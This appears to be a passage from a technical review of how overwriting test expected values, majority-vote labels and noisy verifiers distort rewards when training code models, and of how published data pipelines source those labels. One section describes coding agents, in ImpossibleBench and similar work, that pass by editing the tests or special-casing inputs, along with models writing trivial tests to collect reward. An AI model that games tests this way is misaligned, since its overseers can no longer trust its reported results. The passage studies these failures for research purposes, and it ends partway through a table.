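Reward validity is the degree to which a higher reward means that a program meets its specification better. How overwriting affects it depends on how training uses the reward. Many current systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of candidate solutions to one problem, the tests give each candidate i a reward rᵢ, and the training program compares that reward with the rest of the group. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, gives the formula:

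Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result Aᵢ is the candidate's advantage. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The examples below leave out the division unless stated otherwise, because it changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.

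### Eight candidates for one function

Suppose a model writes eight versions of `is_leap_year`. Five check only whether the year divides by 4, and three apply the full rule. The tests try 2024, 2023, 2000 and 1900, and a candidate gets a reward of 1 only if it passes all four. All eight candidates are right about the first three years, so the outcome depends on the expected value for 1900:

| Expected value for 1900 | Reward of the three right candidates | Reward of the five wrong ones | Group mean | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
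|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `False`, from the specification | 1 | 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| `True`, copied from a wrong candidate | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| Each candidate's own output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, one wrong value out of four reverses the direction of training. The model learns to leave out the century rule, and its average reward rises as it does so, so anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

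### Whose output is in the assertion?

In the last row, a tool repairs the tests separately for each candidate, so a pass shows only that the program ran and gave the same output twice. A function that returns `True` for every year would get the full reward. Correct and incorrect candidates all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Crashes can still affect the reward. If one of the eight candidates crashes and the tool does not accept the crash as expected behaviour, that candidate gets −0.875 and the others get +0.125. The model learns to avoid crashing, which is useful, but a program can also avoid crashing by catching every error and returning a made-up value. A correct program that raises an error that the specification requires would be penalised.

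The problem gets worse if the same model also learns to write the tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes how a single model that can read the candidate code writes trivial tests to collect easy rewards. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rewarding a test just for accepting correct code also encourages trivial tests. With overwriting, the model wouldn't need to write trivial tests, because the tool would make any expected value match the code's output.

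A tool can instead take the expected value from another sample by the same model. A pass then proves that two attempts agree on the tested inputs. Candidates that share the source's mistake get the reward, and correct candidates lose it wherever the source was wrong. If the tool picks its source at random from the eight candidates, it picks a wrong one five times in eight. Averaged over the possible sources, the right candidates get −0.156 and the wrong ones +0.094. More generally, if a share s of the candidates is right and all the others give the same wrong answer, a right candidate's average advantage is

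(1 − s)(2s − 1).

This is positive only if more than half the candidates are already right. The threshold is lower for a function with many possible outputs, because wrong candidates often disagree with each other.

Taking the expected value from an earlier version of the model adds another problem, because the mistake stays in the test while the model improves. Suppose the model has since learned the century rule from other problems, and seven of its eight candidates are now right. If the test still expects `True` for 1900, the seven correct candidates get −0.125 and the wrong one gets +0.875.

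When the tests record the output of the present version of a repository, a pass shows that the candidate behaves like the existing code on the tested inputs. That is the right standard if the task is to refactor the code. If the task is to fix a bug, the same tests reward candidates that leave the bug in place. For example, if the repository contains the faulty leap-year function and three of eight candidates repair it, those three get −0.625. Recorded tests can also protect old behaviour while a model adds a new feature, but they don't check whether the feature works.

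The last possible source is a trusted reference solution. If it applies the full leap-year rule, the expected value is `False` and the first row of the table applies, even if the model that wrote the test first guessed `True`. A pass means the candidate agrees with the reference on the tested inputs. Candidates with bugs still get the reward if no test triggers the bug (without the test for 1900, all eight would pass) or if the reference has the same bug. Correct programs can lose the reward if the reference is wrong, or if the specification allows several answers and the test accepts only one. For instance, a task might ask for a list of distinct words in any order, while the test requires the reference's order.

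### A majority vote can choose the same wrong value

Using the most common output as the label, instead of a single sample's output, removes occasional mistakes on problems the model usually gets right, but it makes the wrong label certain when most candidates share an error. In the example, five of the eight candidates return `True` for 1900, so the vote chooses the wrong label, `True`. A randomly chosen candidate would have been right three times in eight.

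Xu and colleagues use such a vote to train models on programming problems without known outputs. The model writes test inputs, 16 candidate programs run on them, and each program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output. This partial credit does not help the right candidates in the leap-year example. They score 0.75 and the wrong ones score 1, a smaller gap than with all-or-nothing rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. The advantages are still −1.29 for the right candidates and +0.77 for the wrong ones.

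Among programs with a perfect agreement score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, 44.2% of those written by the model Qwen3-4B and 51.9% of those written by Qwen3-8B failed the hidden tests. Some of these programs presumably shared a bug with the majority, while others had bugs that the generated inputs missed. Low scores were more informative, since programs scoring 0.5 or less failed more than 91% of the time.

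A wrong majority can also grow. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the reward makes the popular wrong answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that, under idealised training, the model's most likely answer eventually has all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

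*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of collapse in an experiment on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The share of answers that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. This is close to the worst case, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and its majority answers were almost always wrong from the start.

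Wrong votes don't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that we should judge their effect across a whole batch of problems, because a model's parameters change in response to all the problems together. Unrelated mistakes on different problems may push the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out. But if a model often forgets special cases, wrong labels on many problems could teach the same bad habit, and the mistakes would be less likely to cancel.

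### Why overwriting is not random noise

Several studies have found that training tolerates a fair amount of noise in the reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted all the test results for its group of candidates with probability p, the noise rate. Training with correct results raised the model's average score on separate problems from 0.487 to 0.890. Noise rates up to 20% lowered the trained model's score by less than one percentage point, and 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences; at 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially.

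Inverting every reward in a group reverses every advantage. This happens with probability p, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At 20% noise, the correct leap-year candidates get +0.375 on average instead of +0.625. The training signal is weaker but still correct, and further training on the problem can compensate.

If overwriting has spoiled the decisive test in 20% of problems, the average reduction across all problems could be the same. But on the spoiled problems, correct candidates get a negative advantage every time, and more training makes this worse. The source of the expected values was also wrong on these problems. If that source was the model itself, the reward is wrong on the problems where the model most needs correction.

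A common summary of a checker's quality can hide the same problem. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines J as the probability that a correct program gets the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. In the example, J is 1 with the specified value for 1900 and −1 with the overwritten one. If 80% of problems have a J of 1 and 20% have a J of −1, the average is 0.6, which looks healthy. *Rate or Fate?* models errors as random flips. So does *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which adjusts the rewards using estimated error rates.

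In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random with systematic errors. They call an error systematic if it depends on the problem and the answer, as it does when a test's expected value is copied from a faulty program. They gave models decimal addition and subtraction problems and made the checker wrongly accept or reject certain answers.

Random errors by the checker slowed learning but led to similar final results. Rejecting correct answers written in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only roughly right, accuracy stopped improving at a lower level. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began writing code-like text with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

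Training collapsed mainly when the rewarded behaviour was common at first and went with wrong answers. Leaving out the century rule in the leap-year example meets both conditions, since five of the eight candidates do it and all five are wrong. However, the word "python" earned the reward on every arithmetic problem, while an overwritten test rewards one mistake on one problem.

The milder finding about rejected correct answers doesn't apply to an overwritten test. The arithmetic models could write the right answer in another format, but a leap-year function that correctly returns `False` for 1900 fails the overwritten test however the model writes it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a checker rejects everything from some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau.

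They also tried using a correct checker for some of the steps. In runs where accuracy had stopped improving without it, using it for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent this. In runs where accuracy had collapsed, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but every second step prevented it.

### Experiments that train on wrong answers or tests

None of the experiments below isolates the effect of overwriting. Doing so would require training the same model on the same problems and test inputs, and changing only whether the expected values come from the specification or from observed output.

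In the closest match to overwritten tests, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 math problems, each labeled with a wrong answer that the same model had given before training. Overwriting tests with the output of an earlier version of the model would produce the same kind of label on the problems it gets wrong. An earlier study had used these labels and found that they did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that some of the labels were actually right, and removed 16.4% of the data.

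Training on the remaining labels gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct answers, depending on the benchmark, and no better than rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box. But the model's average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because it was already inclined to give those answers. When only 10% of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 1.5% lower.

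*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes two experiments in training a reasoning model on code. In one, the researchers added problems whose official solution failed some of the tests, or whose tests they could not verify. The model's performance levelled off lower than it did without these problems. The researchers suspect that the model discarded correct algorithms because they failed wrong tests. In the other experiment, they added problems with tests that accepted some wrong programs, and accuracy on separate problems dropped suddenly partway through training. The paper shows both effects only as curves and doesn't report how many of the added tests had wrong expected values.

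Xu and colleagues' experiment comes closer to comparing sources of expected values. They trained with GRPO twice, using the majority's outputs in one run and the true outputs of each problem's public tests in the other. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@16 is the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Training on LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 |
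|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO, majority outputs | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, true outputs | 33.8 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| ERPO, majority outputs | 36.7 | 46.3 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

GRPO with majority outputs slightly improved single-attempt results but reduced the number of problems solved within 16 attempts, as we would expect if training suppressed correct programs that were in the minority. True outputs worked better, but the two runs also used different test inputs and scoring rules. The advantage of true outputs was much smaller on three other benchmarks, where Qwen3-4B averaged 14.3% with them, 13.3% with majority outputs and 13.8% without training.

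ERPO, the researchers' own method, had the best results, although it also uses majority outputs. It leaves out the half of each group that agrees most with the majority and trains the model on the rest, mainly by making programs with low agreement less likely. These programs are usually wrong, so this works well on average. In the leap-year example, ERPO would leave out four of the five wrong candidates but still make the three right ones less likely. ERPO also limits how varied the model's outputs can become, so the improvement isn't only due to how it uses the vote.

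*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) includes a comparison method called PFPO, which turns the candidate programs' outputs directly into tests and trains the model to prefer programs that pass more of them. PFPO slightly improved one model and made two others worse.

Zhang (2026) found a smaller effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests rewarded many programs that failed the extra ones, and an audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of these cases. After 400 training steps, however, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems than the one trained with the original tests, and the analysis put the likely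 maximum difference at 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the model had made the same kinds of mistakes before training.

This suggests that some wrong rewards do little harm, at least for small models and short training runs. But Zhang's experiment measures a milder problem than overwritten tests, because weak tests usually accept correct programs too. If the leap-year tests leave out 1900, all eight candidates pass, so the advantages are zero. An overwritten test for 1900 makes the model less likely to write the correct function.

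### When the program's output is the better label

If the reference solution is sound, taking expected values from its output is usually better than trusting a model's predictions, because a sound reference is right on nearly every input.

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how often predictions can be wrong. When three models wrote tests for MBPP problems, only 42.7%, 69.1% and 72.4% of their tests passed on the reference solutions. This comparison treats the reference as correct, so it can't reveal the reference's own mistakes. A high pass rate can also be misleading. On LiveCodeBench, 99.4% of Qwen3-4B's tests agreed with the reference, but the average test detected only 9.3% of mutants.

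Fan and colleagues also used predicted tests as a reward, without overwriting anything. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 34.7% of problems on average before training and 31.1% afterwards. It solved 32.9% when new tests were written during training. The other two models also got worse. Keeping a model's expected values unchanged can therefore also harm training, partly because some are wrong and partly because the tests are too easy.

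In the same experiments, Fan and colleagues rewarded programs from a group that agreed on the generated tests. This raised the average to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on how they chose the group. Their method also trains the model to write better tests and drops uninformative problems, so agreement alone doesn't explain the gain. The share of wrong programs in the chosen groups fluctuated and sometimes rose during training. When they used just ten problems with reference solutions and tests to adjust the choice of group during training, the average rose to 42.2%, close to the result of training with correct tests throughout.

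Zhu and Kang's second experiment shows how much the reward depends on a correct reference. Models translated questions into SQL database queries, and the reward was 1 if a model's query returned the same result as the reference query, so the expected value came from running the reference. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from the BIRD dataset by hand and had to correct 372 of them. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Applying Cai and colleagues' adjustment for random errors to the original examples did not consistently help, and accuracy stayed 5.1% to 16.3% below the level reached with corrected examples.

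## Which training pipelines take expected values from execution?

Many published training pipelines run a program to obtain or check their expected values. MuTAP, YATE and TestART replace a failing test's expected value by a fixed rule, but none of the seven pipelines in the table below does this. When a test and a solution disagree, the seven mostly discard something or generate it again.

Some pipelines use a program's output as the expected value. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) runs solutions that people wrote for programming competitions. *rStar-Coder* (2025) does the same for existing competition problems, but for newly invented ones it uses a vote among the outputs of 16 solutions from a model. *X-Coder* (2026) uses a vote among the outputs of solutions from several models.

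In other pipelines, a model predicts the expected value, and the pipeline keeps or discards the test based on a program's output. *KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's tests against the same model's solution. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program from a second model. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the solution that came with each problem and trains a test generator called CodeRM on the results. CURE, the method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trains one model to write both code and tests.

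| Pipeline | Source of the expected value | When test and solution disagree | Published check of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | Up to eight human-written programs | Needs two programs that agree on over 90% of inputs | Tests accept 92% to 96% of correct programs written by models |
| rStar-Coder, existing problems | A human-written solution | There is no second value to compare | Assumes that the solution is correct |
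| rStar-Coder, new problems | The most common outputs of 16 solutions | Drops the problem if too few solutions agree | 96.8% of 3,150 labels right, on existing problems |
| X-Coder | A vote among solutions from several models | The majority's output wins | 94.7% of labels right, on problems from TACO |
| KodCode | GPT-4o's prediction | Writes both again, up to ten attempts, then drops the question | 267 of 270 accepted solutions right, on other benchmarks |
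| AceCoder | GPT-4o mini's prediction | Drops the test, and the question if fewer than five tests remain | No error rate in the description of the dataset |
| CodeRM | Llama 3.1 70B's prediction | The model repairs the test | Error rates for the trained generator's tests, but not for its training data |
| CURE | A prediction by the model in training | Keeps the test and adjusts the reward for writing it | Measures the accuracy of the generated tests |

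### Recording the output of trusted programs

The HardTests dataset (He et al.) covers 26,600 competition problems. GPT-4o writes test inputs, or programs that generate them, and the researchers run up to eight human-written solutions on every input. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected values. Nobody predicts a value before execution, so this pipeline, like Randoop, has nothing to overwrite.

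For about a quarter of the problems, comparing the text of two outputs isn't enough, for instance because the order of a list doesn't matter. For these problems, GPT-4o writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent. A mistake in this function can make a test reject a correct program even though the recorded output is right.

He et al. checked their tests by running programs whose official verdicts they knew. They used 1,253 problems and ten programs per problem from each of three models. Averaged over four levels of difficulty, the tests accepted 91.7% of the correct programs from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and 96.5% of those from GPT-4o. They accepted 93.0% of the correct human submissions to 800 problems. These figures show how often a correct program would lose its reward, but not what share of the labels are wrong, because a correct program can also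 fail through a faulty comparison or a time limit.

Taking expected outputs from a trusted solution doesn't guarantee a reliable test. TACO, an older collection, also takes outputs from reference solutions, but its tests accepted only 75% to 79% of the three models' correct programs.

He et al. also trained Qwen3-4B on the same 5,000 or so problems with each set of tests. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTests and fell to 37.0% with TACO. The evaluation had only 105 problems, so these changes amount to one or two problems each. The difference was larger when the model had ten attempts. It solved 56.2% before training, 64.8% after training with HardTests and 57.1% with TACO.

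### Letting several solutions vote

Newly invented problems have no human solution to run. *rStar-Coder* used one model to write 1.57 million problems based on existing ones and another, QwQ-32B, to write 16 solutions to each. It ran the solutions on at least 50 inputs and accepted their outputs as expected values if at least 60% of the solutions agreed on every input. For problems based on difficult ones from the website Codeforces, it lowered the threshold to 40%, so seven matching solutions can be enough. About 24% of the new problems survived the filtering.

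Correct solutions give the same answers, while wrong ones usually differ, and requiring agreement on 50 inputs makes an accidental match unlikely. But this check doesn't help when most solutions leave out the same rule, as in the earlier vote on 1900.

The researchers checked the labels by comparing the vote with human-written solutions on 3,150 inputs from 64 existing problems. The outputs matched in 96.8% of cases, so about 100 labels were wrong. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and expected outputs directly, only 12.7% were right. This shows why a pipeline would run programs rather than rely on predictions, although the comparison favours voting because QwQ-32B, unlike GPT-4o, is a reasoning model.

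With an all-or-nothing reward, it also matters how the wrong labels are spread across the problems. The 64 problems had about 49 inputs each, so the 96.8% figure is compatible with the hundred wrong labels all belonging to just three problems, or with every problem having at least one.

The audit also used human-written problems that QwQ-32B may have seen in training, while the pipeline uses the vote only for invented problems. The invented problems may be less clear, and a vote can't establish the intended meaning of an ambiguous one.

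*X-Coder* takes its candidate solutions from several models to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. It reports that voting labelled 94.7% of outputs correctly on TACO. We can't tell from the two percentages whether mixing models helps, because the problems and models were different.

### Checking predictions by running a solution

In KodCode, GPT-4o writes a solution and a set of tests, and the pipeline runs the tests on the solution. If any test fails, GPT-4o writes a new solution and new tests, without the pipeline checking which was wrong. The pipeline drops the question after ten failed attempts. Xu and colleagues replace the tests as well as the solution because a wrong test, if kept, would reject every correct solution.

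The tests must also cover every branch of the solution, such as both outcomes of an `if` statement. But this requirement can't reveal a rule that the solution leaves out. The faulty leap-year function has no branches, so a single test for 2024 gives it full coverage.

Xu and colleagues tried the procedure on questions that already had tests from other sources. On MBPP, 80 of 90 solutions passed GPT-4o's tests, and 78 of those 80 were right. The researchers reviewed borderline failures by hand, because some correct solutions had failed over input formats or rounding. On LiveCodeBench, 190 of 381 solutions passed GPT-4o's tests, and 189 were right.

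This is indirect evidence about the labels. An accepted solution passes all its tests, so if it is right on the tested inputs, the expected values are right too. But the samples are small. Two errors in 80 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%, and one in 190 with almost 3%. Neither sample includes KodCode's own questions, which a model wrote.

AceCoder starts from 124,000 entries in existing datasets. GPT-4o mini rewrites each question and "imagines" about 20 tests. Zeng and colleagues found severe hallucinations in the tests, so they had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write one program per question and deleted every test the program failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. Based on the averages in the paper, this filtering removed about 39% of the tests and 30% of the questions.

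Zeng and colleagues then trained models with the remaining tests, or with a reward model built from them. Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. These gains show that the tests were useful for training, but they don't show how many of the expected values were right.

The effect of a wrong expected value depends on how the pipeline uses the test. To train the reward model, Zeng and colleagues paired better and worse programs, and the better one had to pass more than 80% of the tests. A correct program could fail three of 16 tests because of wrong expected values and still count as the better one. In reinforcement learning that used the tests directly, a program had to pass all of them to earn the reward. For this stage, they also chose the quarter of questions with lower pass rates and more varied results.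 Wrong expected values lower the pass rate too, so this selection may have favoured questions that had them, along with hard questions.

*CodeScaler* (2026) applies a similar check to existing problems. It keeps a problem only if an official solution passes all its tests, so one wrong test can remove the whole problem.

### Why dropping disagreements keeps shared mistakes

A filter that drops pairs when the test and the solution disagree still keeps pairs in which both contain the same mistake, as discarding failing tests does. The more often a model repeats its mistakes across the two, the less the filter improves the labels.

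Suppose a model includes the century rule in 60% of its leap-year functions and expects the right value for 1900 in 60% of its tests. The table shows what happens to 100 function-test pairs if the mistakes are unrelated, and if the model tends to make the same mistake in both the function and the test. The numbers are invented.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, kept | 36 | 55 |
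| Both wrong, kept | 16 | 35 |
| Only one right, dropped | 48 | 10 |
| Share of kept tests that are wrong | 31% | 39% |

Before filtering, 40% of the tests were wrong. When mistakes are shared, the filter drops only ten pairs and hardly improves the rest, so few disagreements can mean either that the model is reliable or that it keeps making the same mistake.

Retrying can also let in more wrong labels. If 5% of attempts at a hard question produce a correct pair and another 5% produce a pair with a shared mistake, one attempt keeps 10% of such questions and ten attempts keep 65%. Half of the accepted pairs are wrong in both cases, so ten attempts add about 6.5 times as many wrong pairs to the dataset. Xu and colleagues allow ten attempts for a good reason, since dropping every failed question would leave mostly easy ones.

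One of KodCode's two errors on MBPP shows how a wrong solution can pass its own tests. The task was to find the smallest sum of a number's factors. For 105, the answer is 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, but GPT-4o's function considered only pairs of factors, and the best pair, 7 and 15, gives 22. The function passed GPT-4o's tests, either because they repeated the mistake or because none of them used a number for which it mattered.

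Such cases were rare in the audit, where only three of the 270 accepted solutions were wrong. Competition problems often have many possible outputs, so two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same one.

Dropping disagreements can also remove the most useful tests. *CodeScaler* notes that challenging tests often fail this kind of mutual check. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which the inputs that expose errors can also be the ones whose outputs are too hard for a model to predict. Its method, UTGen, trains models to find inputs that expose errors but whose outputs they can still predict, using tests whose expected values come from correct code.

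In AceCoder, for example, the filtering program might lack the century rule for leap years. The pipeline would then delete a correct test for 1900 and keep the other tests, which would reward functions equally whether or not they include the rule.

The results of training on KodCode are consistent with a shortage of hard tests. After reinforcement learning on 9,500 KodCode questions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 64.5% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems, up from 57.4%, but its score fell from 23.0% to 19.9% on medium problems and from 4.4% to 3.3% on hard ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that KodCode contains too few very difficult problems, though the experiment doesn't show whether the filter is the reason.

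### The pipeline closest to overwriting

CodeRM's training data comes closest to containing overwritten tests. Llama 3.1 70B writes a test, and the pipeline runs it on the solution supplied with the problem. If the test fails, the model repairs it using feedback from the Python interpreter. Ma and colleagues added this step because repeated sampling often produced only a few valid tests for difficult problems.

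As with CHATASSERT, the model could copy the observed output from the error message, which would have the same result as overwriting by rule.

This works well if the supplied solution is correct. Ma and colleagues call these solutions ground truth. Some come from TACO and others from a collection that draws on Magicoder-OSS-Instruct, a synthetic dataset that the comparison in *KodCode* lists as having no verified solutions. Some repaired tests may therefore enforce a fault in the supplied solution.

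The pipeline also removes tests that accept wrong solutions from a weaker model. This removes tests that are too easy, but it can miss a fault-enforcing test, which accepts the faulty solution supplied with the problem and rejects programs that return anything else. The paper's main text gives no error rate for the training tests.

Ma and colleagues report how well their finished generator, CodeRM-8B, judges programs on HumanEval Plus, a set of short Python problems. A single unit test, which may contain several assertions, rejected 38.6% of correct programs and accepted 11.2% of incorrect ones. Combining 100 tests reduced wrong rejections to 22.7% but raised wrong acceptances to 16.5%. They use these tests to choose the best of several solutions, so a correct solution that fails some tests can still win if the others fail more.

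### Training a model to write code and tests

CURE uses the disagreement to teach the model which tests to write, rather than dropping or repairing the generated test. Each training problem comes with some trusted tests. A candidate solution's reward is the number of these it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

The reward for a generated test depends on how it treats the candidates. If it accepts every correct candidate, it earns one point for each incorrect candidate it rejects. If it rejects even one correct candidate, it loses one point for each incorrect candidate it accepts. With the three right and five wrong leap-year functions from earlier, the rewards are:

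| Generated test | Right functions that pass | Wrong functions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `is_leap_year(1900) == False` | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | +5 |
| `is_leap_year(1900) == True` | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 | −5 |
| `is_leap_year(2024) == True` | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| `is_leap_year(2024) == False` | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The fault-enforcing test gets the lowest reward, but only if a trusted test has already exposed the five wrong functions. Without a trusted test for 1900, all eight candidates count as correct and every generated test gets a reward of 0.

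After training, the model's predicted tests can also grade programs by themselves. The CURE researchers show when this favours correct programs. Let u be the probability that a generated test is right, a the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. With enough independent tests, correct programs receive higher scores if

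u(1 − a) > (1 − u)b.

If every test tries 1900 and every wrong program lacks the century rule, then a is 0 and b is 1, so more than half the tests must be right. The researchers warn that scores from generated tests can be unreliable for tasks with only two possible outputs. With more possible outputs, wrong programs are less likely to match a wrong test, so b is lower.

Other methods make the code writer and the test writer compete. *Code-A1* uses separate models for the two roles. According to *RM-RF* (2026), UTRL trains one model to write tests that catch the other's bugs, while the other learns to pass them. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) describes self-play in which a model also generates the programming problems. Such training needs a way to check the tests, because the easiest way to make a program fail is to write a test with a wrong expected value.

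### When a coding agent changes the test

Unlike a model that only submits a solution, a coding agent working in a software project can often edit the tests that grade it, so it may respond to a failing assertion by changing the expected value.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often models exploit tests by giving the models tasks they cannot complete honestly. For example, a task could require the correct leap-year rule but include a test that wrongly expects `True` for 1900. An agent could pass by adding a special case for 1900 or by editing the test. An honest agent would fail the test or report the contradiction.

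Frontier models frequently cheated on the benchmark's tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. The tasks are impossible by design, so any way of passing counts as cheating, and the results don't measure how often agents overwrite expected values in particular. The cheating rate could also be much lower on ordinary tasks. The results are from 2025 and don't show how often current models cheat.

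Editing a test is sometimes right. When the shop in the ReAssert example limited its coupon to black pens, the old expected total had to change. In the impossible leap-year task, an agent could write the correct function and change the test's expected value from `True` to `False`. The new value would be right, but no one would have approved the agent's change to the test used to judge its work.

If the scoring program runs the edited test during training, the agent gets the reward whether or not the edit was justified, and it learns to edit tests more often. The scoring program can prevent this by running its own copy of the tests, though the agent could still add a special case to the code to pass them. *R2E-Gym* (2025), a training environment for software agents, combines agents that run tests with verifiers that judge a solution without running it, and reports that their strengths are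 complementary. Such a verifier doesn't rely on test results, so it could notice a special case that passes the tests.

Edited tests that remain in a project could also affect later training. *SWE-smith* (2025), for instance, builds 50,000 tasks from 128 GitHub repositories. If a future dataset reused a test that an agent had changed, its creators would see only the new expected value unless they checked the project's history.

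## How can false failures be removed without losing the specification?

When a test and the code disagree, an overwriting tool deletes the test's expected value and leaves no record of the disagreement. The remedies in this table either keep that value or use something besides the code to judge it. Researchers have tested some of them, and others are inferences from results in earlier sections.

| Remedy | Evidence |
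|---|---|
| Store both values and report the disagreement | Inference |
| Let a written description decide | Tested on short programs and ten real bugs |
| Compare the code with another implementation | Tested, with confirmed bugs in a Java library |
| Check relations between several outputs | Established technique, but using it in place of overwriting is an inference |
| Predict which recorded values are wrong | Tried on one example program |
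| Evaluate test generators on faulty and fixed code | Used in several experiments |
| Keep overwritten tests out of training rewards | Inference |

### Keep both values

The simplest change is to put the observed output in a new test and leave the original test in place. With pytest, a testing framework for Python, the file for the faulty leap-year function could look like this:

```python
import pytest

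@pytest.mark.regression
def test_1900_recorded():
    # Copied from the function's output. Nobody has confirmed it.
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == True

@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, reason="Model expected False. Not reviewed.")
def test_1900_original():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

The first test does the same job as an overwritten one, but the label `regression` shows that its expected value came from the code. The second test is marked `xfail`, so pytest treats its failure as normal and the disagreement doesn't block anyone's work.

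When a developer adds the century rule, the first test fails. Because of `strict=True`, pytest also reports that the second test now passes, which shows the developer that the new output matches the model's original assertion. With ordinary overwriting, the developer would see only the first failure. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that deciding whether such a failure is a regression or a wrong test can require searching through recent changes to both the code and the tests.

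The record should also include the version of the code and each value's source of authority, in Mughal and Bilal's sense. For `False`, the source is at first only a language model's guess, which a reviewer can later replace with a reference to the calendar rule. Tests that passed immediately need this information too, because the model may have copied their expected values from faulty code. ReAssert showed developers both values before a change, and this record would keep both afterwards.

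The main drawback is the need for human review. In the experiment on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, all the code under test contained an injected bug, and about one in nine failing tests exposed it. If only one pull request in ten contained such a bug, and tests for correct code failed about as often, the share would be closer to one in ninety.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* describes a worse case from a comparison by Shang and colleagues. The best model found 8 of 163 Defects4J bugs, with about 135 failing candidates for each test that revealed a bug. At two minutes per failure, a developer would spend four and a half hours finding one useful test. That model was small and is now old, and some of its failures were probably build errors that need no human judgement. But if reviewers can't keep up, the disagreements will stay marked as "not reviewed", and the recorded values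 will become the standard by default.

### Let a description decide

If the code comes with a description, a model can check the disputed value against that description before a person has to. CANDOR, the Java tool from *Hallucination to Consensus*, does this for every expected value, including those in assertions that pass.

In the paper's example, a function takes a list of numbers and returns a sum. It should first square each number whose position is a multiple of 3, and cube each number whose position is a multiple of 4 but not of 3, counting from 0. A bug prevents it from cubing anything. CANDOR's first group of models writes tests from the code alone, so for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the tests they generate check for the faulty output, 27, instead of the correct answer, 147.

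A model called the Requirement Engineer then turns the description into separate requirements. Three reasoning models, the Panelists, check the expected value against these requirements and propose corrections without seeing the code. Another model condenses each Panelist's reasoning, and a Curator compares the three arguments and chooses the final value, here 147.

The researchers tested CANDOR on 160 short programs from HumanEvalJava and 100 harder ones from the website LeetCode. The table shows the share of expected values that were right when the code was correct, for the full system and for versions with one part changed:

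| Version | HumanEvalJava | LeetCode, medium | LeetCode, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
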